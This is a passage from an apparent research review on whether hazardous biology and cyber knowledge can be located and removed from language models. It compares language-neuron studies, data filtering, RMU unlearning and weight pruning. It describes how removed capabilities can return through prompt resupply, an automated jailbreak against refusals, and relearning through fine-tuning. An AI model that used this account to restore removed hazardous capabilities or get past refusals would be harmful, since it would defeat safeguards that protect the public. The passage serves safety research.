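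Low recall would put hazardous documents in the retain set, because any that the labels miss are treated as text to protect. At 98% recall, few would be missed. However, most of the target documents in the test came from the same collection of papers as the keywords, or were lectures, exams and articles rewritten from those papers, so the filter may miss a larger share of hazardous text from other sources.

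A deeper problem is defining the correct label. In this test, a paper counted as a target mostly because the benchmark's makers had put it in their collection. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour usually leaves exploitable grey areas, and they don't try to resolve them. A native speaker can tell whether a page is in Spanish, but two virologists could reasonably disagree about whether a paper on how a virus adapts to a new host is too dangerous to keep.

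The filter worked despite the poor labels. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the flagged documents. Filtering lowered accuracy from 36% to 24%, about the level of guessing, on a version of the benchmark that asks about dangerous knowledge without showing the alternative answers. It lowered the average over four general tests only from 56.1% to 55.5%. The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of target text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

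So imprecise labels can be good enough if the developer is willing to discard a lot of harmless text and train a new model. They are less likely to be good enough for finding neurons to delete in a trained model. If the developer leaves one harmless biology paper out of training, the model can learn the same material from another, but deleting a neuron removes everything it did.

### What neighbours share

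Better labels would not help if the target and its neighbours used the same parts of the model. Language pairs offer a natural experiment because some have much more in common than others. French and Spanish, for example, are closely related and have many similar words. Chinese and Japanese have very different grammars and no established common ancestor, but Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons for the two languages in the largest LLaMA-2 model belonged to both. They suggest the likely reason is that Japanese borrowed many of its characters from Chinese.

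The ratings in their deletion experiment show how much this closeness matters. The table gives how far each language's rating fell, out of 10, when they turned off its own neurons, those of its closest neighbour, and those of each of the other four languages, averaged over the four.

| Language | Own neurons off | Neighbour's neurons off | Other languages' neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 1.09 (Japanese) | 0.60 |
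| Japanese | 1.02 | 0.55 (Chinese) | 0.15 |
| French | 1.69 | 1.62 (Spanish) | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 1.50 | 1.22 (French) | 0.71 |

In all four cases, deleting the neighbour did between 1.7 and nearly 4 times as much damage as deleting an average unrelated language. Four cases from one model are few, and GPT-4's ratings are noisy, but the resemblance premise gives us reason to worry about this pattern. How selectively a capability can be damaged seems to depend on how distant its neighbours are, and weapons-related virology has very close ones.

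Some evidence points the other way. Tang and colleagues also observed that neurons in larger models tended to respond to a single language instead of two or more. If the same were true of subjects, larger models might separate virology from vaccine research more than small ones do. But LAPE had already picked out these neurons for being selective, so the finding tells us little about the rest of the network.

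Programming languages are a harder test because they share keywords such as "if", "for" and "return", and the same algorithm can be written in almost any of them. They are also a fairer test in some ways, because there is rarely any doubt about which language a program is written in. If a search fails on them, bad labels are probably not to blame.

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to eleven programming languages and English. They used up to 50,000 files or articles for each language and selected the same number of neurons for each. They then switched off increasing numbers of neurons and checked whether perplexity rose more in the target language than in the others.

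This worked for most of the languages in Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters. It worked much less well for C# and Java, where the gap between the target and the other languages stayed small. The model also represented programs in these two languages most similarly to equivalent programs in other languages. Kargaran and colleagues infer that the neurons LAPE selected for C# and Java are more widely shared.

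In CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained further, mostly on code, English was the only language that separated clearly. Switching off more than 12,500 neurons for a programming language sometimes damaged other languages more than the target. The researchers suspect that the heavy training on code led the model to share neurons among programming languages, but they did not test this. If they are right, a single branch of a field may be hardest to isolate in a model trained intensively on that field. That would be a problem in biology, where a model with extensive scientific training is also the most likely to be dangerous.

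These results fit the trouble that Pochinkov and Schoots had in deleting Python while keeping other programming skills. English prose is fairly easy to separate from code, but it is harder to separate C# from related languages such as Java. A dangerous part of biology seems more like C# in this respect.

### A neuron that the search would miss

A small invented example shows what this sharing would do to a LAPE-style search for a dangerous subject. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in weapons-related virology, 55% in vaccine research and 50% in general biology. Dividing each figure by their total of 165% gives shares of about 0.364, 0.333 and 0.303. The entropy is then

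$$-(0.364\ln 0.364+0.333\ln 0.333+0.303\ln 0.303)\approx 1.096\text{ nats}.$$

The maximum score for three subjects is $\ln 3\approx 1.099$, and this neuron's score is close to it. The neuron activates often enough to pass the threshold, and slightly more often on the dangerous subject than on the others. But LAPE selects the neurons with the lowest scores in the model, so it would not select this one.

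The developer could get a lower entropy score by choosing different subjects for comparison. Suppose the same neuron is active on only 2% of tokens in legal documents and 2% in recipes. Its entropy across those two subjects and weapons-related virology is about 0.28 nats, so LAPE might well select it. The search would then mislabel a biology neuron as a weapons neuron, since it is still active on 55% of tokens in vaccine research.

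If most of the neurons involved in dangerous virology are like this one, LAPE will fail to isolate the subject, but another method might still find a separable set. LAPE counts how often a neuron is active and ignores how strongly, and a neuron might respond to all three subjects but ten times more strongly to one. LAPE also examines neurons one at a time, which can hide patterns in how they work together. For example, two neurons might each be active on half of the tokens in weapons text and half of the tokens in vaccine text, but always at the same time in the weapons text and never at the same time in the vaccine text. Each neuron alone would have the highest possible entropy for two subjects, yet the pair would distinguish them perfectly over a few tokens.

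Finding such a pattern would still not be enough to remove the subject safely. Deleting both neurons would damage the model's handling of vaccine text as much as weapons text, so the developer would need to disable the combination without changing what else each neuron does. The example gives no reason to rule out other methods that might do better than LAPE, such as scoring a neuron's contribution to the output, looking for features spread over many neurons, or training the model from the start to keep the subject separate.

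### Putting the pieces back together

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even after a developer has completely removed a dangerous subject from a model, the capability could return without any change to the model's weights. They divide knowledge into basic facts and the concepts built from them. Concepts often share facts, so a developer who deletes one concept usually has to keep its facts for the others. Someone can then explain in the prompt how to combine those facts, and the model can work with the deleted concept as if it had never lost it.

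Shumailov and colleagues give a harmless example. A model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer deletes the concept of a tiger but has to keep "big" and "striped" because the concept of a zebra depends on them. If a user then describes a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The argument applies even to unlearning in the strict sense, and no better deletion is available, so the researchers conclude that developers would still need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

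This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it is conceptual and comes with no experiments. One sentence is enough to restore the deleted concept of a tiger, whereas dangerous expertise may involve hundreds of steps, many of which someone had to discover in a laboratory and which a model couldn't deduce from textbook facts. A model could also have all the necessary facts and still fail to put them together. Shumailov and colleagues note that some tasks can't be solved perfectly from descriptions alone. The problem is worse the better a model reasons, so the same deletion would presumably offer less protection in a more capable model.

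The capability could return in two ways. The model could derive what is missing from what it still knows (recombination), or the user could provide the missing material in the prompt (resupply). The evidence for resupply is better. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models performed well even though their training had omitted the subject.

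This test was easy because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract. It shows that the models could still read and apply dangerous material, but not that they could plan with it or fill in gaps. The researchers also point out that people who can search for such material could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. They suggest that a company that controls access to its model might use resupply to let trusted users consult a database of dual-use knowledge while keeping everyone else out.

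A model can sometimes work out a scientific conclusion from other things it knows, but it could recover little of a lost language by reasoning alone. Most words are arbitrary conventions, so a model that had truly lost Spanish could not work out from facts about dogs that the Spanish word for "dog" is "perro", though it might guess some other words from French or Italian.

The difference is less clear for resupply, which researchers have tested with languages that models have barely seen. Kalamang, an Indonesian language, has very little written text, but linguists have produced a 500-page grammar of it. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues put this grammar into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and asked for translations. They then separated the book's explanations from its example words and sentences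 to see which helped. The scores measure how closely the output's words and letter sequences match those of a reference translation, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The whole book roughly tripled the scores, and almost all of the gain came from the examples. When the researchers added word-by-word analyses to the example sentences, the score for translating into Kalamang reached 33.7, which was 0.7 below the score for the whole book. A prompt with about 800 tokens of example translations scored higher than the book, at 38.9, even though the book was nearly 100,000 tokens long. So a prompt can supply part of a language, but none of these scores suggests fluency.

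Later work suggests that models can learn something from grammatical explanations too. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) reports that models can follow written descriptions of a language, contrary to what Aycock and colleagues found. But performance fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of words towards the several thousand needed for a human language. This limit may not last, since developers can train models to learn a language from material in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) does this with dictionary entries, example sentences and passages from grammars.

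A model whose Spanish had been deleted would probably relearn it more easily than it would learn Kalamang, because it would still know Spanish's close relatives. Even so, a few pages in the prompt would probably restore much less of a language than of a dangerous procedure. The breadth of a language, which makes the language results encouraging, also makes its deletion harder to undo through a prompt than the deletion of a narrow hazard.

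Dangerous knowledge may still be localizable, but deleting it would not be enough to remove the capability. Even if a developer found and deleted every parameter that stores a procedure, the model could still follow the procedure after reading it.

### Does rare vocabulary help?

A defender of the analogy might reply that some dangerous material has something like its own language. Specialists use names for strains, compounds and techniques that rarely appear elsewhere. If these words activate their own neurons, a search might find those neurons much as it finds neurons for Spanish.

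The keyword list partly tests this reply. O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 of its terms. Some are very obscure, such as the names of minor groups of viruses, but the sample also includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "immunodeficient mice" and "vertebrate cells", which any biologist might use. These terms had passed two rounds of selection by a language model and a rule that at least 40% of a term's occurrences must be in the target papers. A term can meet that rule and still appear more often in ordinary biology than in the target papers.

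The reply is therefore half right. The filter's 98% recall suggests that the target documents have a recognizable vocabulary, but its low precision shows that many harmless documents share it. A stricter list would flag fewer harmless documents but presumably miss more dangerous ones. The second-stage classifier can do better, but it uses the surrounding text as well as the vocabulary.

Some hazards may be easier than this. The dangerous part of a subject would suit a language-style search if it used terms that appeared almost nowhere else and the model could not express the same ideas without them. The second condition is hard to meet. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost a dangerous term but can still reason about the thing when a user describes its properties under another name. Rare words also identify a topic better than a purpose. Papers on stopping an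 obscure virus and on making it more dangerous will both use its name.

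## Locating and removing subject knowledge in trained models

Measurements of text are only indirect evidence about what happens inside a model. A model could learn from thoroughly mixed documents and still keep its virology in a compact set of neurons. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) looked for school subjects and languages in the same model with the same method, and at first sight the results suggest that subjects are more localized. The neurons for subjects formed visible clusters in the middle layers, while the neurons for languages were more thinly scattered. If clustering made a capability easy to remove, biology would be easier to remove than French.

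### Subjects and languages in one model

Chen and colleagues looked for neurons that affect a language model's answer to a particular question. They used 552 questions on six high-school subjects from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and 600 questions in six languages about facts such as a person's birthplace or employer. They made every question multiple choice, so that the model only had to produce a letter, and varied the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

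They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer. To do this, they raised the neuron's activation from zero to its usual value in 16 steps and measured how sensitive the probability of the correct answer was to the neuron at each step. Some neurons contribute to almost every answer, so Chen and colleagues multiplied each contribution $A_j$ by a factor that shrinks as the neuron turns up in more questions:

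$$\text{score}_j=A_j\times\log\frac{N}{n_j+1}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $n_j$ is the number to which neuron $j$ contributes heavily. With 500 questions and natural logarithms, a neuron that contributes heavily to 4 of them gets a factor of $\ln 100\approx 4.6$, and one that contributes heavily to 99 gets $\ln 5\approx 1.6$. They also discarded neurons that appeared in more than 30% of questions, several of which promoted option letters or words such as "and". This left about 13 neurons for the average subject question and 15 for the average language question, out of roughly 352,000 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

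| Measure | School subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons shared by a pair, range | 35–49% | 2–13% |
| Neurons shared by a pair, average | 41% | 6% |
| Effect of switching neurons off, relative to effect on unrelated questions | 5.6 times | 36.0 times |
| Answers flipped by switching neurons off | 18.2% | 24.8% |

Subjects share far more of their neurons than languages do. Biology shared 47% with chemistry and 49% with geography, whereas French and Russian, the closest pair of languages, shared only 13%. The true overlap is probably higher for both subjects and languages, because the scoring formula penalizes neurons that serve many questions.

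The clusters are not much help to a developer, because software can zero a neuron in layer 3 and another in layer 30 as easily as two neurons side by side. Clean removal depends on whether anything else needs those neurons, and by this measure languages are much easier to remove than subjects, despite being more scattered. Languages seem easier to damage selectively because they share fewer neurons, which complicates the idea that it is because each has its own location in the network. The difference in location is also fairly uncertain. It rests on heat maps of the network, and it differs from Tang and colleagues' finding that language neurons cluster near the input and output.

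The comparison also isn't perfectly fair, because the subject questions came from school examinations while the language questions asked for simple facts about people and organizations. The type of question therefore changed along with what Chen and colleagues were trying to locate. They also switched off only the dozen or so neurons they had found for one question at a time, so the ratio of 5.6 shows how selectively they could disturb a single answer. They did not delete all the biology neurons together and measure the effect on chemistry, and the 47% overlap gives little reason to expect that chemistry answers would have been unharmed.

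Switching the neurons off also left most answers unchanged, flipping fewer than one in five on subject questions. That was far more than the 0.3% flipped by switching off random neurons, but the low rate suggests that the model usually had enough information elsewhere to choose the same option.

Another of their results looks more like strong localization, but it does not show that removing the neurons associated with a subject would remove the knowledge. Using only the activity of those neurons, they could predict the right answers to new questions almost as well as the whole model could. Their accuracy matched the model's in biology (96%) and geography (89%), and was 67% in chemistry, against the model's 71%. However, the neurons could be carrying answers that the model worked out elsewhere.

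### Why a subject can survive pruning and still be hard to remove

More recent evidence suggests that knowledge of biology may take up unusually few neurons. In *DART-ing Through the Drift*, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the compute needed to run models by using fewer neurons. Their method, DART, adds up the squares of each neuron's activations over a stretch of text, keeps the neurons with the highest totals and switches off the rest. To see which layers mattered, they pruned 70% of one layer at a time in a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and tested it on several MMLU subjects. Scores often improved in high-school biology but consistently fell in high-school world history.

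Tyagi and colleagues infer that knowledge of biology depends on a fairly compact set of neurons, while knowledge of world history is spread across many. They suggest that switching off unrelated neurons may reduce interference. This is plausible, but MMLU's world history questions usually quote a historical passage, while its biology questions are mostly short. Pruning may therefore have damaged the model's ability to read long questions more than its knowledge of history.

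A developer might not be able to remove a model's knowledge of biology even if that knowledge is compact. DART keeps the neurons most active on a subject and switches off the others, so its results show whether the remaining neurons are enough to answer biology questions. To remove biology, a developer would have to delete those neurons instead, and the model's other abilities would have to work without them.

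A model's knowledge of a subject can be confined to a fraction of its neurons and still be impossible to separate from its knowledge of another subject. Suppose biology and chemistry both depend on the same 30% of neurons and on nothing else. Removing the other 70% would not impair either subject, but no developer could remove one subject without removing the other.

Tyagi and colleagues found some sharing of this sort. They used prompts from one subject to decide which half of the neurons to keep, then tested the model on 20 subjects. The neurons kept for high-school mathematics also worked well for statistics, accounting and econometrics. The larger model they tested, with 8 billion parameters, was more likely to do best on a subject when the neurons had been chosen for that subject, which suggests less sharing. This is mildly encouraging and fits Tang and colleagues' observation that larger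 models have more neurons specific to a single language, but a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

Biology's tolerance for pruning was also measured by pruning one layer at a time. When Tyagi and colleagues removed 70% of feed-forward neurons across the whole network, average accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, fell from 58.1% to 28.5% in the smaller model and from 66.6% to 34.1% in the larger one.

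Another of their experiments shows that a model can fail to write about a subject even when the knowledge is still in its weights. They asked a model to write about electric cars and then about Italian cooking, and switched off half its neurons while it was still writing about cars. It finished the first topic fluently but produced only a series of headings for the second. When they switched the neurons back on at the 400th token, it wrote a normal account of Italian food. When they waited until the 500th, it did not recover, although all the neurons were available again. This is one prompt, but the knowledge was in the weights throughout both runs, though the model's output alone would have suggested otherwise.

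### Lowering scores on hazardous knowledge

None of these experiments used hazardous subjects. The main public test for those is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its first version had 1,520 four-choice questions on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Publishing truly dangerous material would have helped attackers, so the experts wrote questions about its precursors, its components and closely related topics.

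There is some evidence that the proxy works. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning. However, a multiple-choice test measures knowledge much better than the ability to use it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring model might still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon.

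They also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which they called CUT in the first version of the paper. RMU makes no attempt to find the neurons that hold the hazardous knowledge. It picks one layer, trains the model to produce useless activations there when it reads hazardous text, and trains it to leave its activations on ordinary text alone. In simplified form, it minimizes

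$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h'(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h'(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert^2,$$

averaged over tokens, where $x_f$ is text from the forget set and $x_r$ is text from the retain set. The original model's activations at the chosen layer are $h$, and the updated model's are $h'$. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled up by a constant $c$, which makes them hard for later layers to process. The second term penalizes changes on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets how much this matters.

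The table gives accuracy before and after RMU as percentages.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

By this measure, RMU was very selective. Zephyr lost 84% of its margin over guessing on hazardous biology but only 3% of its margin on MMLU. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn the chemistry questions, because they were less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

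### The damage to neighbouring subjects

The average MMLU score is a poor test of whether a method preserves knowledge of subjects close to the hazardous one. Virology is one of 57 subjects, so if all counted equally, a 30-point drop in virology would lower the average by about half a point. Li and colleagues therefore also reported separate scores for nearby subjects. These are the results for CUT, the first version of the method.

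| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |

Virology scores fell to about the level of guessing in both models. Computer security scores also fell sharply, especially in Yi, which lost almost two thirds of its margin over guessing. Li and colleagues say their method removes too much, including introductory material they wanted to keep, and they found the same problem with RMU. College biology scores fell much less, so the damage was worst in the subjects closest to the target.

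The choice of retain set may be partly responsible. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing text that they could have used to protect the neighbouring subjects. But RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, apparently because training on similar text taught the model some of what it was supposed to forget. They therefore used general Wikipedia text, which gave the method little information about where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. They released the closer text so that a better method might use it. Until one does, developers have to choose between protecting neighbouring subjects and removing the hazardous knowledge.

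They repeated the exercise on Zephyr with harmless subjects from MMLU, again using CUT.

| Subject to forget | Accuracy on the subject | Accuracy on a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics: 34.6 → 33.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics: 45.6 → 36.8 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 → 32.4 |

The losses range from almost nothing in mathematics to nearly everything in jurisprudence. Zephyr was not much better than guessing at mathematics to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose, and jurisprudence is arguably just part of law. Still, the results resemble what happened when Tang and colleagues switched off language neurons, which damaged closely related languages more than distant ones. Li and colleagues chose physics, economics and law because these subjects seemed relatively separate from the rest of MMLU, so they should have been easier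 cases than virology.

For some uses, the loss may be acceptable. A general chatbot doesn't need to be an expert on viruses, and Li and colleagues suggest that developers give the original model to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. This is a reasonable way to manage the damage, but the public model may still have to lose useful knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

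### Low scores with the knowledge still in place

RMU changed the weights in only three layers, and the model's scores on hazardous knowledge fell sharply while its general scores barely moved. The hazardous knowledge may still have been stored elsewhere, so these results don't show that it is even somewhat localized. Corrupting the activations in one layer can stop later layers from using knowledge stored in their own unchanged weights.

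A newer method shows this more clearly because it changes no weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) sorts the forget set into clusters of similar documents and records the model's average activation on each cluster. When a user asks a question, a separate network compares the question's meaning with these clusters. If the question is similar enough to one of them, the system rotates the model's activations at one layer away from the direction associated with that cluster, without changing their overall size. Other questions go through the model as usual.

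With this system running, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Turani and colleagues report 28.20% and 57.50% for RMU, so the newer method did slightly better on both. It did not remove any of the knowledge, though a developer who saw only these scores might conclude that it had done so more cleanly than RMU. Turani and colleagues state that the content remains in the model's parameters, and that anyone who has the weights or can delete the stored directions can recover the original model.

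Much of the selectivity comes from the gate, which recognizes the topic of the question before the model answers, so it doesn't show that cybersecurity has its own region of the network either. Turani and colleagues tested the gate's contribution on a different benchmark of facts about fictional authors. When they removed the gate and applied a single rotation to every input in a 1-billion-parameter model, the model's general usefulness score fell to zero. Locating the topic in the user's text was enough to produce a very selective drop in scores.

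RMU goes further, since it leaves no switch that restores the original model. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the answers from the altered models' activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated jailbreak on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It broke through the original Yi model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. These results are fairly good evidence that the unlearned models can't retrieve the knowledge, at least under these attacks, but they aren't evidence that it was removed. In the first version of the work, further training on cybersecurity text restored the lost performance.

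### Whether finding knowledge helps to remove it

If localization is useful for removal, methods that search for the right parameters should do better than methods that don't. Li and colleagues made one such comparison using selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which identifies parameters that are much more important for the forget set than for the retain set, then shrinks them. Of the methods they tried on hazardous knowledge, SSD is the closest to the approach that the argument from languages supports.

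SSD lowered Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous biology only from 63.7% to 50.2%, and it lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 40.7%. The model therefore lost about a third of its margin over guessing on hazardous biology and about half of its margin on MMLU. RMU, which doesn't search for hazardous parameters, did far better on both tests. This is only one comparison, though, and SSD was at a disadvantage because it was designed for image classifiers and Li and colleagues had to adapt it to language models. A better search might have found a better set of parameters. Still, the result shows that a search can return supposedly hazardous parameters even when changing them harms the model's other knowledge more than its hazardous knowledge.

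Research on individual facts raises a more general doubt about whether locating knowledge in a model helps in editing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located facts by garbling the name of a person or thing in a prompt, restoring the model's original activations at one layer, and measuring how far the right answer came back. They then edited the model's weights at different layers. The location results barely predicted which layer would be best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored.

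Restoring activations shows where information passes through the network, which may differ from where the weights store it, so another way of locating facts might predict editing success better. The finding also concerns single facts, which are much smaller targets than a subject. Even so, it undermines the common practice of treating a successful edit as strong evidence of where information is stored, because an edit in one place can override information stored in another.

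*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) tested in controlled experiments whether unlearning works because changes are restricted to supposedly relevant parameters. It found no strictly determined set of parameters that has to change. If several different sets will do, a developer may not need to find the "right" one. That would make unlearning easier in general, but it would weaken the argument from languages, which assumes that clean removal depends on finding the right parameters.

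In *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to turn a large general model into a small specialist by keeping one skill and discarding the rest. They found that skills were often not perfectly localized in any set of parts that pruning could separate. Even so, pruning could produce better specialists than training a small model to imitate the large one. A specialist can still be useful if it keeps some neurons that also serve other skills. Imperfect localization is a bigger problem for a developer trying to remove hazardous virology, because leaving shared neurons in place may preserve the hazard, while removing them may also remove useful biology.

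Of these results, Pochinkov and Schoots's pruning of code is the most favourable to localization, because removing neurons selected by their activity harmed performance on code far more than on general text. But their trouble with Python suggests that this advantage shrinks when the retained ability is close to the target. Even RMU could not remove hazardous biology without also damaging knowledge of ordinary virology.

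## Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

When Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from models, the models also lost knowledge of ordinary virology. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues instead looked for the weights a model needs to write harmful answers on any topic. Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters (40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the model could no longer refuse.

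### Scoring a weight by its effect on the answer

The method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), starts with pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers. For each pair, the loss is $\mathcal{L}=-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{request})$, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. Each weight $W$ then gets a signed importance score, averaged over the pairs:

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W}.$$

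The gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, so setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I(W)$. A weight with a negative score helps produce the harmful answer. For example, a hypothetical weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the answer about 10% less likely. If the gradient were +0.2 instead, deleting the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. If we ignored the sign, we would delete both kinds of weight, and their effects would partly cancel out.

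Many weights that support harmful answers also support everything else. To spare these, Orgad and colleagues score the weights again on ordinary instructions and answers. This time they ignore the sign, because a large effect in either direction suggests that a weight is worth keeping. If $H_q$ is the fraction $q$ of weights that most support harmful answers, and $B_p$ is the fraction $p$ that matter most for benign tasks, they delete the set difference

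$$H_q\setminus B_p,$$

meaning the weights that are in $H_q$ but not in $B_p$.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $q$ was 0.004% and $p$ was 0.07%. If the final deletion was no more than about 0.001% of the model, most of the weights that best supported Llama's harmful answers must also have been important for benign ones. The deletion therefore removed only the weights that supported harmful answers and were less important for benign ones. Orgad and colleagues likewise say that the deleted weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, and that a model that keeps only these weights collapses.

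LAPE selects neurons by how often they fire, while B-TAP selects weights by their effect on the output. B-TAP can remove a single weight and leave the rest of the neuron working, whereas deleting a neuron removes thousands of weights at once. Even if a neuron is used for both weapons virology and vaccine research, some of its weights might matter for only one of them.

Activity can also guide the choice of individual weights. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores each weight by multiplying its size by a weighted difference between its input's activity when a prompt asks for a false answer and when it asks for a true one. The method then rescales the top 4% of weights in each matrix, thousands of times more weights than B-TAP deletes. The paper also tests a rule that takes the set difference between two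 activity rankings. The two rules chose almost entirely different weights, yet both made models more honest when ordered to lie, so apparently, as with unlearning, editing different sets of weights can produce a similar effect. On one benchmark, the average rate of honest answers was 63.0% before editing, 84.9% with the new rule and 76.6% with the other.

### How far harmful answers fell

Orgad and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They tested the models on requests involving malware, physical harm, hate speech, adult content and privacy violations, using eight kinds of jailbreak. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving credit for specific, relevant information, so an answer that complied but said nothing useful scored low.

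With refusals removed, the best settings cut harmfulness on the dataset used to develop the method by 82% in Llama and by 91% to 95% in the Qwen models. They lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 150 requests from another dataset, Llama's harmfulness score fell by only about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). The 32B model had scored 0.66 on the development requests before pruning, so it may have kept more than half of its ability to give harmful answers. The pruning settings may have differed between these tests, but the effect was clearly less complete on the second dataset.

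The results also varied with the type of attack. Under two of the eight attacks, the pruned Llama's score was more than 99% lower than the original model's, but under another, in its strongest form, the score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24. Pruning worked in all ten languages tested, so the deleted weights don't seem to be specific to one language. For plain requests, Llama's average score across the languages fell from 0.085 to 0.005.

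Pruning left most ordinary abilities intact. Llama's TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64, and its average on a set of reasoning and language tests fell from 0.63 to 0.58. The largest losses were in following instructions, partly because the pruned models refused too often. When they couldn't refuse a harmful request, they often produced incoherent text, including one answer that repeated a single letter.

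Orgad and colleagues also deleted random weights, matching them to the set selected for pruning in size, number of weights from each matrix and magnitude. This had almost no effect on harmful answers or on anything else, so the choice of weights matters. But when they spared the top-ranked weights and deleted the next group in the ranking, harmful answers also fell, though by less. The weights' importance seems to decline gradually, with no sharp boundary around a harmful part of the model.

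Harmful answering is localized here in the sense that it depends on few weights, but those weights are scattered through much of the network. The researchers tried deleting only the ones within a continuous run of layers. In Llama, using a run that covered half the layers worked as well as deleting all of these weights, but no run they tested that covered a quarter came close. In the Qwen models, even half the layers were not enough.

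Different kinds of harmful answers also depend on many of the same weights. Orgad and colleagues chose weights using one category of request and tested the pruned model on another, after removing examples that belonged to both. For instance, when they chose weights using malware requests and tested on privacy violations, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights chosen for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but almost not at all with the weights for factual questions.

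This transfer suggests that the weights support something the harmful answers share, such as going along with a request that the model has learned to treat as forbidden. Malware and hate speech have little subject matter in common, so weights that serve both are unlikely to store knowledge about either. The transfer also means that the method does not isolate individual hazards. None of the five categories was weapons biology, where a useful answer would require much more expertise.

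An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, used this shared mechanism to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the latest version, pruning the weights for harmful answers reduces emergent misalignment only occasionally. Orgad and colleagues now treat the two as distinct problems, which suggests that harmful behaviour is not a single thing that one deletion can remove.

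*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), by another group, uses a different method that scores parameters without gradients. It also finds large reductions in unsafe outputs with minimal loss of general performance. This makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to B-TAP, but it doesn't show that the two methods find the same weights.

### The same method aimed at facts

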